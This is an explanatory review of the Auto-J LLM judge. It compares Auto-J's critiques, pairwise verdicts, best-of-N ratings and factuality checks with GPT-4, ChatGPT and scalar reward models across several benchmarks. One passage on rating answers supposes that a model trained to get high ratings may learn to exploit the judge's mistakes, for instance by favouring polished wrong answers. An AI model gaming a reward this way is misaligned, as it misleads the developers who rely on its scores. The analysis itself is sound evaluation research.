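*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested Auto-J on a wider range of tasks and found its critiques worse than GPT-3.5-turbo's. Its nine tasks include translation, chat, mathematics and code. For each answer, GPT-4 drafted a reference critique, which people checked and corrected. GPT-4-turbo then scored each model's critique from 1 to 10, with the reference fixed at 8.

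GPT-4's scores correlated better with people's when it had reference critiques (0.66) than when it didn't (0.47). It had none on Eval-C, which is another reason to trust the students' verdicts more than GPT-4's.

| Critic | Poor answers | Medium answers | Good answers | Correct answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 8.39 | 8.08 | 7.86 | 6.07 | 7.84 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.80 | 4.73 | 4.63 | 6.04 | 5.21 |
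| Auto-J | 4.87 | 4.38 | 4.24 | 3.10 | 4.21 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-13B (base model) | 3.53 | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.70 |

Auto-J is weakest on correct answers, where it scores lower than its base model. Its training is a likely cause, because GPT-4 drafted the training critiques under instructions to list only shortcomings. A model trained on such critiques is unlikely to conclude that an answer is fine. Eval-C could hardly reveal this problem, since it mostly uses the answers that people liked less. Auto-J is therefore likely to find fault with good answers when it is used to decide whether an answer needs fixing.

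Critiques of correct answers account for only part of the gap, since GPT-3.5-turbo is also ahead at the other three levels of quality and on all nine tasks. The grading can't easily explain the gap either, because GPT-4 drafted the references and any bias towards its style should have helped Auto-J.

Auto-J did better than its base model on chat, summaries, mathematics and code, but worse on translation (3.58 against 4.52), question answering and harmful requests. Language may partly explain the translation result, because the examples in Lan and colleagues' paper are translations from English into Chinese, and Auto-J's makers had removed non-English samples from their data.

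### Right verdicts with unreliable reasons

*CriticEval* also tested comparisons of two answers. Auto-J picked the right answer in both orders more often than GPT-3.5-turbo (49.3% of the time against 40.7%), but its written comparisons scored lower (4.63 against 4.92).

This is still a problem for newer judges. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), a separate team from Auto-J's, point out that developers commonly train generative judges by rewarding only the final choice. With two answers to choose from, a judge can often be right even when its critique is unreliable, and the reward then reinforces the bad critique. Auto-J's training data had a similar gap, because the filter checked GPT-4's verdicts but not its reasons.

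To fix this, the team also rewards the critique. A second model, which first learns from human critiques, lists the points a good critique should make and marks each as covered, missing or wrong. The judge gets extra reward for covering these points, but only if its verdict is correct. The team trained two open models this way, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, using human critiques for only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs. Both models improved on all seven benchmarks for judges, which suggests that training a judge to give better reasons can also improve its verdicts.

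## Rating answers and using the ratings as a reward

Auto-J's third task is to rate answers so a program can pick the best of many. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-4 gave higher grades to the answers Auto-J picked than to those ChatGPT picked. But a scalar reward model trained on the same comparisons did about as well as Auto-J. In a later test against human scores, Auto-J's ratings were only slightly better than ChatGPT's and much worse than a newer GPT-4's.

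### Picking the best of 32 answers

On Eval-R, each judge picks the best of 32 answers to each of the 116 questions, and GPT-4 grades the pick. Ties for the highest rating go to the answer with the highest output probability, meaning the one the small model was most likely to write. Li and colleagues repeated this best-of-N selection using only the first 8 or 16 answers. The table shows GPT-4's average grades for each small model's answers.

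| Judge | LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, N = 8 | LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, N = 32 | Vicuna-7B, N = 8 | Vicuna-7B, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 8.21 | 8.34 | 7.49 | 7.97 |
| Open-Assistant's reward model | 8.17 | 8.25 | 7.51 | 7.66 |
| ChatGPT | 8.20 | 8.14 | 7.28 | 7.32 |
| SteamSHP | 8.02 | 7.84 | 7.47 | 7.66 |
| Vicuna-13B | 8.09 | 8.05 | 7.19 | 7.63 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-13B (base model) | 8.13 | 8.16 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
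| WizardLM-13B | 7.93 | 7.94 | 6.32 | 6.88 |

With 8 answers to choose from, Auto-J has almost no lead. With 32 it is ahead for both models, but the paper gives no margins of error. If the difference between two judges' grades had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across questions, the standard error of the average difference would be 1.5 / √116, or about 0.14. Auto-J's lead of 0.09 over Open-Assistant's model with LLaMA-2-Chat-7B could then easily be due to chance, while its lead of 0.65 over ChatGPT with Vicuna-7B could not.

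The paper also gives no average grade for answers chosen without a judge, so we can't tell how much selection by Auto-J raised the grade. *Self-Judge* includes this baseline for a different judge. It used AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. When the judge picked the best of 32 answers, WizardLM-13B's win rate rose from 89.17% to 92.48% on the first version of the benchmark, and from 12.03% to 15.90% on the harder second version. This kind of selection can therefore help, but Auto-J's gain could be larger or smaller.

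In one of the paper's examples, the answer with the highest grades contains two errors. A user in Kansas has received divorce papers from an ex-partner who claims that they had a common-law marriage and wants a share of the house. Auto-J gave Vicuna-7B's most probable answer a 4, the answer Auto-J picked from the first 8 a 5, and the one it picked from all 32 a 6. GPT-4 graded these answers 4, 6 and 9. The last answer is the fullest and sensibly recommends a local lawyer. But it says the couple bought the house together, although the user stresses having bought it alone. It also treats the lack of a ceremony as evidence against a common-law marriage, which by definition doesn't need one.

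Li and colleagues used the ratings only to select among answers the small model had already written, and did not train a model on them. Training would be a harder test, because a model trained to get high ratings may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. This is a real risk with Auto-J, which often picks a polished wrong answer over a plainer correct one.

### Is a scalar reward model just as good?

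Li and colleagues also ran this test with a scalar reward model they had trained on Auto-J's pairs. When choosing from 32 answers by LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, the reward model's picks averaged 8.42 and Auto-J's averaged 8.34. With Vicuna-7B, the averages were 7.94 for the reward model and 7.97 for Auto-J. These differences are too small to favor either judge, so writing a critique before each rating brought no clear benefit for selecting answers.

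Auto-J's ratings did follow GPT-4's grades more closely. Across 1,993 graded answers, the Pearson correlation (1 for a perfect straight-line relationship, 0 for none) was 0.57 for Auto-J and 0.39 for the scalar model. It may seem odd that the scalar model picked equally good answers despite this, but the way such models learn probably explains it. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, give the usual formula for the probability that answer A is better than answer B:

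P(A is better than B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the model's score for an answer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the model added 5 points to the score of every answer to one question, its predictions would stay the same, so training does little to make scores comparable across questions. That lowers a correlation calculated over many questions at once, but does no harm when choosing among answers to the same question.

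By contrast, WizardLM-13B's ratings correlated better with GPT-4's grades (0.41) than those of Open-Assistant's model (0.36), yet it made the worst picks from Vicuna-7B's answers. Each of the 1,993 answers was also the top choice of at least one judge, so they are not a random sample, and Auto-J's correlation on ordinary answers could differ.

For best-of-N selection alone, the scalar model is more practical because it doesn't have to write a critique of each of the 32 answers and its scores rarely tie. Auto-J makes more sense when a person will read the critiques, or when one model has to both compare pairs and rate single answers.

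Ye and colleagues found that a generative judge trained differently from Auto-J had a small advantage over a scalar model. They trained both from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same human preferences. For the generative judge, they sampled several judgments of each pair of answers and trained it to prefer those that reached the right verdict, whereas Auto-J only learned to imitate good judgments. The generative judge chose the better answer in 72.4% of creative-writing pairs, against 69.4% for the scalar model. In mathematics and code, the two were within a point of each other. However, the generative judge compares two answers at a time, so finding the best of 32 would take at least 31 comparisons.

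### GPT-4 as both teacher and grader

Auto-J was trained on GPT-4's judgments, and GPT-4 also graded the answers on Eval-R, so we can't tell from the best-of-N results whether Auto-J judges well or just shares GPT-4's preferences, for example for long, well-structured answers.

Li and colleagues had Auto-J rate the AlpacaEval answers of 53 open models, then ranked the models by their average rating. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order, was 0.97 with the ranking based on GPT-4's verdicts. This is the paper's most impressive correlation, but again they didn't compare either ranking with human opinion.

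The task was also fairly easy because the models differed widely in quality. GPT-4 judged that the best model beat the reference model 95.6% of the time, while the worst did so 21.8% of the time. The correlation falls to about 0.86 among GPT-4's top 20 models and about 0.71 among its top 10. GPT-4 ranked Auto-J's base model 17th, while Auto-J ranked it 10th. Auto-J can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but it is less reliable at comparing models of similar quality.

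A second judge that was not used in training can reduce this problem. *ArGen* (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning, then evaluated it with a held-out judge. This judge and the one used in training both found large gains in safety and staying on topic, but they differed on helpfulness.

### Too few different ratings

Auto-J uses only part of its ten-point scale. Of the 960 ratings it learned from, only 34 are above 6.5, and the average is about 4.2. The average ratings it gave the 53 models on AlpacaEval were all between 4.3 and 5.7. A rating of 5 therefore doesn't mean an answer is mediocre, and a cutoff of 7 would reject nearly every answer.

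GPT-4 itself gave much higher ratings, averaging around 8 for the picked answers. The answers were different, but the instructions probably contributed to the gap too. GPT-4 gave the training ratings after merging two lists of shortcomings, which probably lowered them.

Ties are common because Auto-J uses so few different ratings. In the sample record in Li and colleagues' repository, the first three of the 32 answers are all rated 6. When the top answers tie, the small model's output probability determines which one is chosen, so some of the choices credited to Auto-J don't come from its ratings alone.

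Ties also help explain why Auto-J chooses between two answers much less accurately when it rates each separately than when it sees both together. Kim and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the better answer got the higher rating, so they treated every tie as an error. When answers tie for the top rating, it would therefore make sense to have Auto-J compare them directly instead of using output probability to break the tie, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

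Averaging makes coarse ratings more useful. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, and if the ratings there vary as much as in the training data, a model's average rating has a standard error of about 0.06. That is small compared with the 1.4-point gap between the best and worst models, but larger than many of the gaps between models ranked next to each other.

Single ratings can also change from run to run. Kim and colleagues had each judge rate the same answers three times with random sampling, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Auto-J scored between 0.50 and 0.62 on three test sets, and GPT-4-1106 scored between 0.74 and 0.84. The example code in the repository turns random sampling off, which makes the ratings repeatable but not more accurate.

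### Comparison with human scores

The best check on the ratings is FLASK, a test set that includes human scores. Kim and colleagues used 2,000 of its answers, written by four chatbots from 2023, and measured how closely each judge's ratings followed the human scores.

| Judge | Pearson correlation with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.679 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.573 |
| Prometheus 2 (larger version) | 0.555 |
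| Auto-J | 0.473 |
| ChatGPT | 0.450 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-13B (base model) | 0.263 |

Auto-J's training clearly helped, since its base model scored far lower. Its ratings also correlated slightly better with people's scores than with GPT-4-1106's (0.430), which is modest evidence that it learned more than just GPT-4's preferences.

The comparison was probably unfair to Auto-J. Kim and colleagues supplied a reference answer and a scoring guide for each question, but ran Auto-J with its own input format, which includes neither. When they removed the reference answers from GPT-4-1106's input, its correlation fell to 0.616, still well above Auto-J's.

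### Factuality and toxicity

A general rating is a poor way to check one particular quality. Huang and colleagues tested whether judges could detect false statements on HaluEval and toxic content on ToxicChat. They turned Auto-J's ratings into yes-or-no verdicts by searching for the cut-off that worked best. They ran Auto-J with its original instructions and with instructions adapted to the task.

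| Test | Auto-J, adapted instructions (%) | Auto-J, original instructions (%) | ChatGPT (%) | GPT-4-1106 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements in answers to questions | 58.3 | 59.6 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| False statements in summaries | 53.1 | 53.5 | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| False statements in dialogue | 63.1 | 64.5 | 72.1 | 84.5 |
| Toxic content | 87.4 | 87.7 | 95.1 | 94.5 |

Auto-J matches ChatGPT only on answers to questions, and trails GPT-4-1106 in every comparison. On toxic content, its F1 score is only 52.2%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4-1106, even though its accuracy looks high.

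Telling Auto-J what to look for made almost no difference to its ratings. Huang and colleagues' same table shows that adapted instructions raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9% on SALAD-Bench, where the judge picks the safer of two answers. Auto-J can evidently follow a new instruction when comparing answers, which contradicts their view that the rating result is further evidence that it has lost its general abilities. One possible reason its ratings hardly changed is that it learned to rate from only 960 examples, all with the same instructions.

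### How later papers used the ratings

*Reformatted Alignment* (2024), from the same research group as Auto-J, used Auto-J's ratings to score models. The paper rewrites the answers in a training dataset into a clearer format and tests whether models trained on the rewritten data are better. It used GPT-3.5 and Auto-J as the judges on AlpacaEval to avoid the cost of GPT-4.

GPT-3.5 preferred the new version in all six comparisons. Auto-J's average rating rose in four, stayed the same in one and fell in one, and no change was larger than 0.14 points. All the averages were between 4.56 and 5.15. Such small changes are weak evidence that the rewriting helped, especially since Auto-J's training criteria favor headings and lists, which should have raised the reformatted answers' ratings.

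Ye and colleagues, a separate team, tested Auto-J against their own judge, but only at comparing pairs of answers. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, Auto-J chose the better answer in 93.0% of ordinary chat pairs, but in only 40.0% of hard ones and 50.5% of reasoning problems. Their judge scored 91.3%, 79.6% and 87.1%. Auto-J would therefore be a risky source of rewards for training a model to reason.

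Developers now regularly use judges in training. According to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), they typically have a large model judge a smaller model's answers, and then train the smaller model on the preferred ones. They also use judges to filter out poor training examples. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes such judges as closely related to generative reward models, which write out an evaluation before giving a reward.

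Some recent papers score answers by prompting general-purpose models that have no special training as judges. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, has four of these models rate answers from 1 to 9. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to score answers from 0 to 10, and checks 100 of the scores against GPT-4.1-mini, a model from another company. Small commercial models like these can now do the cheap, large-scale rating that Auto-J was built for, but two papers are too few to show how many researchers still use Auto-J.
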